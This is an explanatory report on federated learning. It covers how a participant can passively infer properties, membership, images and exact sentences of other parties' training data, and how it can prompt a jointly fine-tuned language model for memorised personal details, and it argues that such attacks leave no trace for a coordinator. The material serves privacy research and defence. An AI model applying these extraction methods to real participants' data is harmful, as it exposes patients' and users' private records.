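# Detecting privacy attacks that a participant runs on its own machine during collaborative training

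## What do the coordinator and the participants see during collaborative training?

In collaborative training, which most papers call federated learning, several parties train one machine-learning model by exchanging changes to the model while each party's data stays where it is. The name dates from 2016, when McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A keyboard that predicts the next word has to be trained on real messages, which people have good reasons not to upload. Hospitals have the same problem with patient records. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) gives the example of a brain tumour for which no single site held enough data to train a model. The institutions trained one together without moving any records to a central site.

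In collaborative training, a coordinator, usually a server, sends the shared model to the participants ("clients" in most papers), who train it on their own data. The coordinator then combines the results they send back. Participants have reason to worry about the coordinator, since it receives results computed from their data. Each participant also receives the shared model, which is computed from everyone else's data, and can study it on its own machine. Whether the coordinator can detect a participant doing more with the model than training it depends first on what the coordinator sees.

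### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round of training into five steps. The coordinator picks the participants for the round. They download the current global model and a training program. Each participant trains on its own data. The coordinator then collects the results and uses them to compute the next global model. Training on phones usually takes between 500 and 10,000 rounds, according to the same paper.

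The standard recipe for the last three steps is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the 2016 paper. Participant $k$ holds $n_k$ records and starts from the global model $w_t$, a long list of numbers (the parameters). It splits its records into small batches. For each batch $b$ it nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

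Here $\ell$ measures the error, the gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes through its data the participant has a local model $w_{t+1}^k$. The coordinator then takes an average in which participants with more records count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

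where $n$ is the number of records held by all the round's participants together. The difference $\Delta_k$ is participant $k$'s update. Some systems transmit the local model and others the difference. This makes no odds for privacy, because the coordinator knows $w_t$ and can turn either into the other.

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, train a diagnostic model this way. They hold equal numbers of records, and the model has a single parameter, currently 10.0. (Real models have millions or billions.) Local training moves the parameter to 10.4 at A, 9.8 at B and 10.7 at C. The updates are therefore +0.4, −0.2 and +0.7. Their average is +0.3, so the parameter in the next global model is 10.3.

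### What reaches the coordinator

In the plain protocol, the coordinator sees all three updates and knows which hospital sent each one and when it arrived. It also knows how many records each hospital trained on, because federated averaging needs those counts for the weights, as *Federated Art Chase* (2026) notes. This information makes up the transcript, which is everything the coordinator receives from a participant, including its arrival time.

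The coordinator sees little of what happens on a participant's machine. In one of McMahan and colleagues' illustrations, a model trains on 600 examples in batches of 50, with 20 passes through the data, or 240 steps. A coordinator that received the result would see the net change to the model but none of the individual steps. It also would not see the data, any other program running on the machine, or how many copies of the model the participant had saved. It would know the number of records only from the participant's own report.

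Many systems deliberately leave even less information in the transcript, because a single update can reveal a lot. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that common text models contain parameters that change only when a particular word occurs in the training data, so anyone who reads a phone's update can list the words its owner has recently typed. The formula above uses only the sum of the updates, so these systems can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the coordinator the sum and hides the individual updates.

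The basic trick can be done by hand. The hospitals' updates, counted in tenths, are 4, −2 and 7. All arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits and adding 100 if the result is negative. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. In this example, A and B agree on 31, A and C on 58, and B and C on 12.

- A sends 4 + 31 + 58 = 93.
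- B sends −2 − 31 + 12 = −21, which becomes 79.
- C sends 7 − 58 − 12 = −63, which becomes 37.

The coordinator receives 93, 79 and 37, which look like random numbers. Their sum is 209, or 9 modulo 100. Each secret number was added once and subtracted once, so the secret numbers cancel and leave 4 − 2 + 7 = 9, which represents the correct total of +0.9.

Most of Bonawitz and colleagues' paper deals with phones that drop out partway through and leave their masks uncancelled. In their solution, each phone hands out encrypted fragments of its secrets beforehand, so that the remaining phones can help the coordinator remove those masks. This requires the coordinator to track which phones have replied, so it can see whether and when a participant sent something, even though secure aggregation hides what was sent.

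*CQSA* (2026), a proposal for combining secure aggregation with defences against sabotage, notes that secure aggregation can hide individual updates from the coordinator and so limit its ability to notice a participant that deviates from the protocol. A test that inspects hospital A's update works only if the coordinator can read that update.

### What reaches a participant

A participant sees the global model in every round it joins, as well as its own data, its own update and everything else on its machine, where it can run any code it chooses. Federated averaging doesn't require it to delete old models. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that a participant with saved copies can isolate the others' contribution by subtraction.

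Take hospital A. It kept the old global model, 10.0, and has now received the new one, 10.3. The difference is 0.3. Hospital A knows that this is an average over three hospitals, so the three updates must add up to 0.9. Its own update was 0.4. That leaves 0.5 for B and C together, or 0.25 each on average, which is right: −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5. When hospitals differ in size, A takes off its own weighted share instead:

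$$(w_{t+1} - w_t) - \frac{n_A}{n}\Delta_A = \sum_{k \neq A} \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$$

With millions of parameters, A does the same sum for each of them.

The other hospitals' records push each of a million numbers up or down, and a participant can learn a good deal about those hospitals' patients from all the numbers together, though almost nothing from any single one. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) starts from this remainder and recovers whole sentences of other participants' text.

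The subtraction works only if Hospital A knows its own weight in the average, which requires the total number of records, or the number of participants if all count equally. This is seldom secret within a small group, and *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025), a study of data theft by participants, assumes that the attacker knows how many participants there are. Even then, Hospital A cannot separate B's update from C's. It knows that they add up to 0.5, but they could equally be −0.2 and 0.7 or 0.1 and 0.4. Melis and colleagues therefore warn that an attacker may learn something about the training data without being able to trace it to a particular participant. With only two participants this ambiguity disappears, because the remainder is the other participant's update.

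Shrikanth and colleagues treat the remainder as an average of gradients, which is convenient for an attacker because a gradient has a known mathematical relation to the records used to compute it. *Federated Art Chase* stresses that an update is a scaled gradient only if the participant took one plain training step. After several steps, or with one of the more elaborate training methods in common use, the subtraction still gives the others' combined update exactly, but that update is harder to interpret.

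Secure aggregation does not prevent any of this. It hides the individual updates from the coordinator, but hospital A uses only the new global model, which the coordinator must still publish. Hospital A knows more than a coordinator under secure aggregation, because both know the total of 0.9 but only A knows that its own update contributed 0.4.

| | Coordinator, plain protocol | Coordinator, secure aggregation | Hospital A |
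|---|---|---|---|
| Global models | All | All | Those of the rounds it joins |
| A's update | 0.4 | A masked number | 0.4 |
| B's and C's updates | −0.2 and 0.7 | Masked numbers | Only their sum, 0.5 |
| Record counts | Each hospital's | Only the total is needed | Its own, and often the total |
| Arrival times | Yes | Yes | Only its own |
| Other computation on A's machine | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

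### Hospitals and phones

Hospital A could subtract because it took part in two consecutive rounds. Whether a participant can do this depends on the setting. In cross-silo training, the participants are a few known organisations, such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues give a typical range of 2 to 100, and each can join every round. In cross-device training, the participants are phones or other devices. There are potentially billions of them, and perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in a given round. Avent and colleagues expect a phone to join only once while a given model is being trained. Such a phone never receives the second model it needs for the subtraction, and even if it did, the result would combine the contributions of many devices.

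*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two Google systems for training models on data from phones. In the older system, phones computed updates under secure aggregation and could contribute only once in a set period, for example 144 hours. In the new system, which Google already uses for its phone keyboard, phones upload encrypted training data once, and all the training happens on servers inside trusted execution environments. These are protected parts of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Because phones in the new system do no training, they have no sequence of intermediate models to compare.

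A curious participant can therefore observe the most in cross-silo training, where catching one would also be most useful. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that hospitals, banks and factories may be identifiable institutions with contractual obligations, while the participants in cross-device training are difficult to vet. A coordinator that suspects an identifiable institution can contact it.

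### Names for what an attacker does

Suppose hospital A wants to learn about the other hospitals' patients. In a passive attack, it trains as agreed, sends its honest 0.4, and analyses the models it receives as part of training. In an active attack, it alters what it sends so that the others' data leaks more in later rounds. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction, in which passive attackers follow the protocol and active ones alter messages. A party that follows the protocol but tries to learn more from what it sees is called honest-but-curious, a term from cryptography.

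NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the following three attacker goals as separate kinds of privacy attack.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the hospitals trained only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a neighbour's record was used reveals the neighbour's diagnosis.

Property inference means working out a fact about the training data that the model was not meant to reveal. Melis and colleagues used a model that classified faces by gender to infer whether the people in another participant's photos wore glasses. Hospital A might try to learn whether B has begun to treat many patients from a particular town, although the diagnostic model has nothing to do with towns.

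Reconstruction goes furthest. The attacker recovers training examples or close likenesses of them, such as a patient's scan.

Researchers disagree about which participants count as honest-but-curious, which causes confusion about what a detector can catch. Melis and colleagues describe an attacker who trains for an extra goal of its own and uploads the resulting updates. They call the attack active but the attacker honest-but-curious, because every message has the proper form. Others would call such a participant malicious. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* uses its own label, "maliciously curious", for a participant that tampers with its updates to steal data. A saboteur can tamper in the same way, but wants to ruin the model.

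Papers also differ on how to classify a participant that imitates others' data with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one fabricates examples and the other judges them. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) classifies this participant as honest-but-curious, on the assumption that it uploads accurate parameters. Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026), in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, classifies it as malicious, on the assumption that it alters its local copy of the global model. For detection, the useful test is whether the uploaded update differs from the one that honest training would have produced. By that test, Melis and colleagues' attacker is active, and a participant that alters a spare copy of the model but uploads an honest update is passive.

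Kuehne-Schlinkert, who writes about groups of five to fifty named organisations with a trusted coordinator, says it is impossible to stop participants from reasoning about models that they legitimately receive. The coordinator can realistically aim only to detect it, so that the group can quarantine or expel the participant, or pursue it under contract. Hospital A's subtraction shows why even detection is difficult. The hospital could not begin until the new global model arrived, and by then the coordinator already had its honest update of 0.4.

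## What can a participant learn about the others by extra computation on its own machine?

After a round of training, hospital A has both the old and new global models and can work out the combined update of hospitals B and C. It can study either that update or the global model itself, and both attacks are passive. Since 2018 researchers have tried both, mostly on small groups. Their results range from guesses slightly better than a coin toss to whole sentences recovered word for word.

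### A property of the others' data

The early results are dated because they come from small networks that classified faces and short texts, but later attacks still build on the same ideas. For example, Melis and colleagues detected glasses through a shared gender classifier. Their attack starts from auxiliary data, which here means photos that the attacker has gathered and labelled as showing glasses or not.

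In each round, the attacker takes the global model it receives and computes two gradients, one on a batch of its photos with glasses and one on a batch without. After enough rounds, it uses these labelled gradients to train a second, much simpler model, called a property classifier, to tell the two sorts apart. For images, the best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees (50 in this case). The attacker then subtracts its own update from the total, as hospital A did, and runs the property classifier on the remainder.

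This works because a network that learns to recognise gender also learns other distinctions. Melis and colleagues found that the early layers of their network grouped faces by race, which the task did not require, and only the later layers grouped them by gender.

In the main test, two participants trained a shared model on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public set of 13,233 face photos, and exchanged a gradient after every batch. Melis and colleagues scored the attacker's property classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random batch with the property above a random batch without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.0. While the shared model was learning to classify gender, the attacker's classifier scored 1.0 for sunglasses and 0.94 for ordinary glasses.

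That set-up favored the attacker because there was only one victim, and half of the victim's batches consisted entirely of photos with the property while the rest had none. With 12 participants the AUC on LFW was around 0.8, and it fell further as more joined. The attack worked better on text. When the task was to identify who wrote a review, it could still detect some authors among 30 participants by their distinctive vocabulary.

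Federated averaging makes inference harder still, because each update blends a participant's whole dataset. Melis and colleagues tested this setting with groups of three and five participants, trying to detect whether a certain person appeared in the photos. They succeeded for two people, each of whom appeared in 80% of one participant's photos, and failed for two others. The attack fails if the shared model happens not to separate the relevant features.

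An attacker who knows when each participant joined can sometimes work out whose data it has found, which could help hospital A tell B's data from C's. In another test, a new participant joined at round 250 with photos of one person, and the classifier's score for that person rose sharply right afterwards.

Training the property classifiers took less than 60 seconds on average and needed no graphics processor. The attacker also had to compute the labelled gradients, which amounts to a few extra training steps per round.

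### Whether a particular record was in the data

Melis and colleagues also found a form of membership inference that takes very little computation. It uses the word-specific parameters that Bonawitz and colleagues warned about, or the place-specific parameters in models of places. The attacker lists the words or places whose parameters changed and checks whether the list includes every word or place in the target record.

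One test of this attack used location data from the app FourSquare, with 15,548 users in New York and a model that predicted gender. With batches of 100 records, 99% of the records that the attacker declared present were in the batch, and the attacker missed none. With batches of 2,000, that 99% dropped to 62%, because a large batch covers so many places that almost any record seems to fit.

The trick works only for models with such parameters. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) describes a more general attack based on the training procedure. As training lowers the model's error on each record it uses, it also pushes that record's gradient towards zero. The attacker therefore computes a record's gradient under several saved global models, and a second neural network predicts from the pattern whether the record was used in training.

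With four participants and CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures, the attacking participant correctly judged whether a record was in the training data 72.2% of the time. A curious server, which saw every update separately, was right 79.2% of the time. Half of the test records were in the training data, so guessing would have scored 50%. On hospital discharge records from Texas, the participant was right only 62.4% of the time, which is weak evidence about any individual patient. With a different network on CIFAR-100, the attack's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five.

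The CIFAR-100 attacker also knew in advance that 15,000 particular pictures were in the training data, and Nasr and colleagues used them to train its second network. Hospital A would rarely have anything comparable for hospital B. They also built a version that needs no known members, and it was about as accurate on finished models (75.0% against 75.1% for one network). Even this version needed some of the attacker's records to be in the training data, although the attacker did not need to know which.

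Saved models from late in training were the most useful, so a participant that stays to the end and keeps every model is best placed to run the attack. In the server's version of the attack, five snapshots from the first 25 passes through the data gave 57.4% accuracy, and five from passes 100 to 300 gave 85.1%. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the model's error on individual records from round to round and found the same pattern. The gap in error between records inside and outside the training data widened markedly after about 60 rounds.

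Passive membership inference by a participant does not seem to have become much stronger since 2018. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) includes a passive attack as a baseline, and on the same Texas records it scored 64% when the participants held similar data and 62% when they did not. The set-ups differ, so the match with Nasr and colleagues' 62.4% is only rough. (The active attack that the paper proposes reached about 90%.)

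Much of the recent work studies attacks by the server rather than by a participant. In *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the server decides whether a record belongs to a given participant by comparing that participant's updates with everyone else's. This comparison requires individual updates, which only the server receives. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) calls the curious server the predominant threat model for federated language models, though it also lists curious participants as possible attackers. High success rates from this literature should not be applied to hospital A without checking who the attacker was.

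### Rebuilding the others' pictures

Reconstruction attacks reveal far more than a yes-or-no answer. In *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (2024, revised June 2025), Wilson, Yue and colleagues showed that one participant can recover recognisable versions of its peers' images from two successive global models.

The attacker subtracts one model from the next and divides by the learning rate to get an average gradient. It then creates dummy images, computes the update they would have caused, and adjusts their pixels to bring that update closer to the real one. After many adjustments, the dummy images start to look like the training images. This is called gradient inversion, and most earlier work on it assumed a curious server with access to each participant's own gradient.

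A participant has only the mixture, so Wilson and colleagues treat all the images as if they belonged to one large participant. The attacker then needs to know only the total number of images, which it can find by trial and error. Its own images are part of the mixture, so it can tell that a guess is good when they come out clearly.

The experiments used two, four and eight participants, each with 16 images and three training steps. The raw reconstructions had odd colours and measured 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 128 by 128 for the originals. Wilson and colleagues then sharpened the reconstructions with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can also remove noise. Their main quality measure was LPIPS, in which a neural network estimates how different two images look to a person, with 0 for identical images. Sharpening improved the score by 20 to 30%, and in one series of tests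 with two to eight participants, scores were roughly 0.24 to 0.36. Quality fell steadily as the number of participants grew, both on LPIPS and on SSIM, an older measure that compares the structure of two images. With 16 participants, some images were still good, but others were distorted or unrecognisable.

Wilson and colleagues also offer a second kind of post-processing, in which the diffusion model generates a new, photorealistic picture that resembles the raw result. These pictures contain invented detail, and Wilson and colleagues say nobody should score them pixel by pixel. An attacker who reconstructed a patient's scan this way could not tell which details were real.

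How well the attack works depends on how far the pretence of a single participant departs from the truth. For equal batches, Wilson and colleagues calculate that the expected error is proportional to

$$\eta^2\,\tau(\tau-1)\,\frac{K-1}{N}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tau$ the number of local training steps, $K$ the number of participants and $N$ the total number of images. With one step the error is zero. Going from three steps to eight raises $\tau(\tau-1)$ from 6 to 56, so the error grows about ninefold. The attack also assumes that each participant trains on a single batch per round. McMahan and colleagues' example of 240 steps over 12 different batches breaks that assumption and has far too many steps.

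The attacker must also work out the images' class labels first, and the participants must share a learning rate. The experiments attacked the first round, when the model was still untrained, and Wilson and colleagues note that their method works best on simple models with little training. Membership inference worked better later in training, so a participant that is present throughout can use one attack early and the other late.

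They give no running time, but they assume the attacker is an institution with enough computing power to run the reconstruction while taking part in training. This assumption is more realistic for a hospital than for a phone.

### Rebuilding the others' text

Gradient inversion is harder with text than with images, because a name or telephone number has to be exact, while a picture still looks right if its pixels are slightly wrong. Shrikanth and colleagues' attacker proposes complete sentences and tests whether each one was in the training data, instead of gradually adjusting a guess.

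It starts from the remainder after subtracting its own gradient, and proceeds as follows.

1. It reads off which words occur in the others' text. In one test it found 866 of 921 in this way.
2. It assembles these words into candidate sentences, guided by the gradient and by the model's own sense of what reads naturally.
3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have caused and checks whether that gradient is present in the remainder, at the same strength for several of the sentence's words.
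4. It subtracts the contributions of the confirmed sentences and starts again with what is left.

In the main test, four other participants had each trained on 32 sentences from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Seven more passes recovered another 49, because subtracting the sentences already found exposed others that their stronger signals had masked. None of the 100 was wrong. In a similar test on 128 sentences from emails of the energy company Enron, the recovered text included names, telephone numbers and a street address.

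Earlier methods work poorly when there are more words than numbers in the list the model uses to represent each word. The smallest model here uses 768 numbers per word, and the main test had up to 2,048 words (strictly tokens, which can be parts of words). Shrikanth and colleagues ran three earlier methods, all designed for a curious server, and none recovered a single sentence exactly.

However, these sentences were at most 16 tokens long. On longer Enron texts, the attack recovered everything at lengths up to 48 tokens, but at 96 tokens recovery dropped sharply and a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. Recovery also fell as more sentences were mixed together, to a little over 40% at 512 sentences and toward zero in still larger mixtures.

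The greatest restriction on the attack is the type of model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which mixes information between words, and a feed-forward part, which handles each word separately. In GPT-2, Mistral and many others, the attention part comes first. Shrikanth and colleagues designed the attack for Pythia and GPT-J, in which both parts start from the same input (an arrangement called parallel-residual). The feed-forward part of the first layer therefore receives each word before any mixing, so the attacker can calculate how it responds to every word and use this to separate the words' contributions to the gradient.

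Without that shortcut, the attack recovers little. On GPT-2, a reduced version recovered 38 of about 2,200 sentences exactly and accepted 19 that were wrong. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32. The remaining threat is much smaller than the headline result suggests, but it is not zero, and the method is only weeks old.

It also recovered nothing when the coordinator combined the updates with FedAdam, an alternative to plain averaging that rescales each parameter's change, or when the gradients contained random noise. More local training steps did not reduce recovery, which was the same across 20 combinations of step count and learning rate. This contrasts with Wilson and colleagues' result, possibly because a few small steps barely change a pretrained language model, so successive gradients stay nearly the same.

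The attack recovered 91 to 100% of 32 sentences in 34 to 69 seconds on a single A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. It recovered 84 to 100% of 64 longer sentences in 11 to 19 minutes.

### Questioning the finished language model

A participant can also ignore the updates and prompt the global model, which may have memorised other participants' data and may repeat it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, tested this with five simulated participants that fine-tuned language models on Chinese court documents. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose.

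The attacker finds every personal detail in its own documents, such as a name, address or date of birth. It uses the 50 tokens before each detail as a prompt, which gives 71,006 prompts. The model continues each prompt 15 times, producing about 1.07 million outputs. Hu and colleagues counted how many of the 8,870 details that only the victim held appeared at the start of an output. Qwen1-8B produced 2,034 of them (22.9%), and Baichuan2-7B produced 2,568 (29.0%).

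When the attacker added shortened versions of the prompts, bringing the total to three million, coverage rose to 56.2% on Qwen1-8B. Coverage reached 56.6%, the study's highest figure, when the attacker first trained a copy of the global model on its own prompts and details. The attack is still passive because the copy never leaves the attacker's machine.

These percentages are a poor measure of what the attacker learns. About one output in 520 contained a new detail in the basic attack, and one in 9,000 with the larger set of prompts. Hu and colleagues could identify those details because they had the victim's list. An attacker would have no such list to check its million names, dates and addresses against.

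A more serious problem is that the original models, which were not fine-tuned on the participants' data, produced almost as many details. Hu and colleagues ran the same prompts on them and published the overlaps. For Baichuan2-7B, the counts add up to 2,568 details from the jointly trained model and 2,566 from the original. For Qwen1-8B, they add up to 2,483 and 2,319. The original Baichuan2 produced 405 details that the jointly trained model did not, and the jointly trained model produced 407 that the original did not. Hu and colleagues treat those 407 as evidence of memorisation, but two rounds of random sampling from the same model would also differ.

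Hu and colleagues' test of a defence supports the same conclusion. They replaced the labelled personal details in the training data with asterisks and trained again, and coverage on Qwen1-8B fell only from 22.9% to 22.7%. They suggest that the original models had already seen these public court documents, and that the labelling had missed some details. Both explanations are plausible, but either way most of the hits did not depend on the joint training.

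They also tested OLMo2-7B and Llama-2-7B, which they say had no Chinese legal documents in their original training data. After one round of joint fine-tuning, coverage was 23.0% and 26.4%, respectively. This would be strong evidence if the same models had scored much lower before fine-tuning. That comparison is needed because common names and plausible birthdays will turn up by chance among a million outputs.

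Jointly trained models memorise some text. In a preliminary experiment, Hu and colleagues prompted such models with the actual opening words of training records, and their continuations were closer to the originals than those of untrained models. But a court seldom has the opening words of another court's files, which this method requires.

Most of the prompting experiments finished within 200 hours on a single A6000, a graphics processor for workstations.

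### What the attacks cost

An attack that takes two hundred hours would occupy one processor for more than a week, while Melis and colleagues' property classifier needed less than a minute on an ordinary processor. Joint training keeps a participant's machines busy for much longer than a minute. A coordinator that looked for heavy computing would therefore miss some of the attacks that need the least computation, even if it could measure the load on every participant's machines. Longer attacks don't have to run during training, because they work just as well on a saved model a month later.

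| Attack | What the participant observes | Computing | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, property | The others' combined update, over many rounds | Under 60 seconds without a graphics processor, plus a few gradients per round | AUC of 1.0 for sunglasses with 2 participants, around 0.8 on LFW with 12 |
| Melis and colleagues, membership | Which words or places changed the model | A comparison of lists | 99% of claimed members correct with batches of 100, 62% with batches of 2,000 |
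| Nasr and colleagues, membership | Several saved global models | A PC with four graphics processors | 72.2% correct with 4 participants, against 50% for guessing |
| Wilson and colleagues, images | Two successive global models | An institution's resources; no running time given | Recognisable images with up to 8 participants, only some with 16 |
| Shrikanth and colleagues, text | Two successive global models | 34 seconds to 19 minutes on one A100 | 84 to 100% of 32 or 64 sentences on Pythia, under 2% on GPT-2 |
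| Hu and colleagues, personal details | The final global model | Mostly within 200 hours on one A6000 | 20 to 57% of the victim's details, most of which the original model also produced |

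## Why does an attack that only observes leave no trace in the shared training?

Hospital A can run every attack in the table above and still send the coordinator its honest update of +0.4. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (Enthoven and Al-Ars, 2020) states that passive attacks "leave no trace of their execution" and are generally impossible to detect. The paper's brief explanation is that the attacker does not need to change anything in the system.

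### The argument in steps

Imagine two versions of hospital A, one honest and one curious. They have the same records, machines and network connection, and both run the coordinator's training program. The curious version also studies the models it receives.

1. In the first round, both versions get the same global model, run the same program on the same records and send the result.
2. The curious version does its extra work on saved copies of the models. It stores what it learns in a place that the training program never reads.
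3. The coordinator computes the next global model from the updates. The curious version's update was no different, so the next global model is no different either, and the second round begins just as it would have done without the attack. The same goes for every later round.
4. Any test for attackers takes the transcript as its input. Both versions produce the same transcripts, so the test flags them equally often.

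"The same" here means that the transcripts have the same distribution, so the curious version is as likely as the honest one to produce any given transcript. The transcripts need not match exactly, because even two honest runs differ. The training program shuffles the records before splitting them into batches, so a second run might give +0.41 instead of +0.4, and the reply might arrive a little later.

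More computing power or a more sophisticated test doesn't help the coordinator. Asking extra questions doesn't help either if the attacker answers them honestly. Kuehne-Schlinkert, who built an audit out of such questions, concludes that no question can distinguish an attacker from an honest participant if the computation the attacker reports is honest.

Two recent attacks only observe the shared training. Hu and colleagues specify that their attacker does not poison its data or manipulate the model's weights. Shrikanth and colleagues' attacker contributes its own gradient as usual.

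### Thirty rounds of false alarms

Suppose the coordinator has a test that wrongly flags an honest participant in 2% of rounds. The test also flags a passive attacker in 2% of rounds. Over 30 independent rounds, the probability of at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

The test flags 45% of attackers and 45% of honest participants, so a coordinator that tried it only on attackers might wrongly think it works. In a group of ten hospitals with one attacker, the test flags four or five on average, and a flagged hospital has a one in ten chance of being the attacker, the same as before the test.

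The 45% figure assumes that the rounds are independent. If the same unusual records trigger the test every round, the flags concentrate on some participants, so fewer participants have at least one. The rate of being flagged is still the same for attackers and honest participants.

### A limit on every test

In practice an attack might change the transcript slightly, and then the question is how much a test can gain from the change. The total variation distance measures this. Let $P$ be the distribution of an honest participant's transcripts and $Q$ the distribution of an attacker's. For any set $S$ of possible transcripts, compare the probability that an honest transcript falls in $S$ with the probability that an attacker's does. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any choice of $S$ can produce:

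$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_S |P(S) - Q(S)|$$

For example, suppose the coordinator records only whether each reply is early, on time or late. For honest participants the probabilities are 30%, 50% and 20%, and for attackers they are 20%, 50% and 30%. The largest gap for any set of outcomes is 10 percentage points, so the distance is 0.1.

A test amounts to a choice of $S$, namely the transcripts that it flags. Its true-positive rate is $Q(S)$ and its false-positive rate is $P(S)$, so

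$$\text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate} \le d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

*Secure Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that some test reaches this limit. In the example, that test flags anyone who replies late, which is 30% of attackers and 20% of honest participants. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, give the equivalent formula for guessing. If a participant is equally likely to be honest or an attacker, the best guess is right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} d_{TV}$, or 55% here.

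Privacy researchers normally use this bound to limit what attackers can learn. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2022), for instance, uses it to limit how well anyone can tell which records trained an image generator. Here it limits how well the coordinator can detect an attack. A purely passive attack has a distance of zero, so every test has equal true-positive and false-positive rates.

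### A delay of ten milliseconds

Now suppose that hospital A does its extra work before replying, which delays each reply by 10 milliseconds. Reply times also vary for ordinary reasons, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. The delay therefore shifts the distribution by $s = 0.1$ standard deviations. Ertan and van Dijk give the total variation distance between two normal distributions that are $s$ standard deviations apart:

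$$d_{TV} = 2\Phi(s/2) - 1$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For $s = 0.1$ this is about 0.04, so the best one-round test has an advantage of 4 percentage points. It flags every reply that arrives more than 5 milliseconds later than the honest average, which catches 52% of attackers and 48% of honest participants.

Averaging over 30 independent rounds helps the coordinator because the delay stays at 10 milliseconds while the standard deviation of the average shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, to about 18 milliseconds. This raises $s$ to about 0.55 and the advantage to about 22 points. The best test then flags 61% of attackers, but it also flags 39% of honest participants, which is too many to justify expelling a hospital based on the result. If the coordinator accepts only 1% false positives, the test catches slightly under 4% of attackers.

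With enough rounds, the coordinator could detect even this small delay. Reaching an advantage of 90 points would take about 1,080 rounds if the coordinator knew exactly how long an honest reply from hospital A takes on average. That is a generous assumption, and Kuehne-Schlinkert found timing unreliable in practice.

All these figures drop to zero if hospital A replies first and does the extra work afterwards, for example overnight.

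### What would break the argument

The argument depends on the extra work not interfering with training, which an attacker can easily arrange by using separate hardware or idle time. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, point out that an attacker can run a passive attack offline, on more powerful hardware, after capturing the messages. If the attack and the training compete for one processor, the training may finish later. According to Kuehne-Schlinkert, standard attack software runs inside the training loop, so an attacker has to do some engineering of its own to separate the two.

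An attack can also change the update by disturbing the training program's random choices. These come from a generator that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the attack code draws numbers from the same generator, every later draw shifts and the records fall into different batches. The changed update usually doesn't reveal the attack, because one random shuffle is as plausible as another. The change would be detectable if the coordinator had prescribed the seed and somebody could rerun the training to compare the results. An attack with its own generator leaves the training program's random choices unchanged.

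To leave no trace, the attacker must also take part exactly as often as it would have without the attack. Models from late in training help membership inference most, so the attacker has a reason to stay to the end. If it would otherwise have dropped out, staying is a trace of the attack, but a very weak one, because honest participants also stay.

Finally, the attack stays passive only if nothing the attacker learns changes what it sends later. If hospital A reconstructs some of B's scans and adds them to its own training records, its updates change. Hospital A might instead use the information outside the training, for example by opening a clinic in the town where many of B's patients live. Hospital B might notice the clinic, but the transcript would stay the same.

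All of this applies to a coordinator that sees only the transcript. Enthoven and Al-Ars's phrase "no trace" is too strong if it includes hospital A's own premises, where anyone with access to the machines could find evidence such as saved models and a busy processor. Trusted hardware is one attempt to give the coordinator some of that evidence.

The argument also compares two versions of the same hospital, but real hospitals differ, and curious ones might have something visible in common. If only hospitals with fast machines could run reconstruction attacks, a fast reply would be slight evidence of an attack. But a test based on reply speed would flag an honest hospital with fast machines just as often as a curious one.

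### Why cryptographers do not try to detect it

In the honest-but-curious model, also called semi-honest, cryptographers assume this kind of curiosity and aim only to limit what a participant can learn.

*Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (Canetti, Feige and colleagues, 1996) describes the usual standard for security. In an ideal world, all parties give their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party, which computes the result and hands it back. A protocol is secure if an attacker can learn no more from the real exchange of messages than it could in the ideal world.

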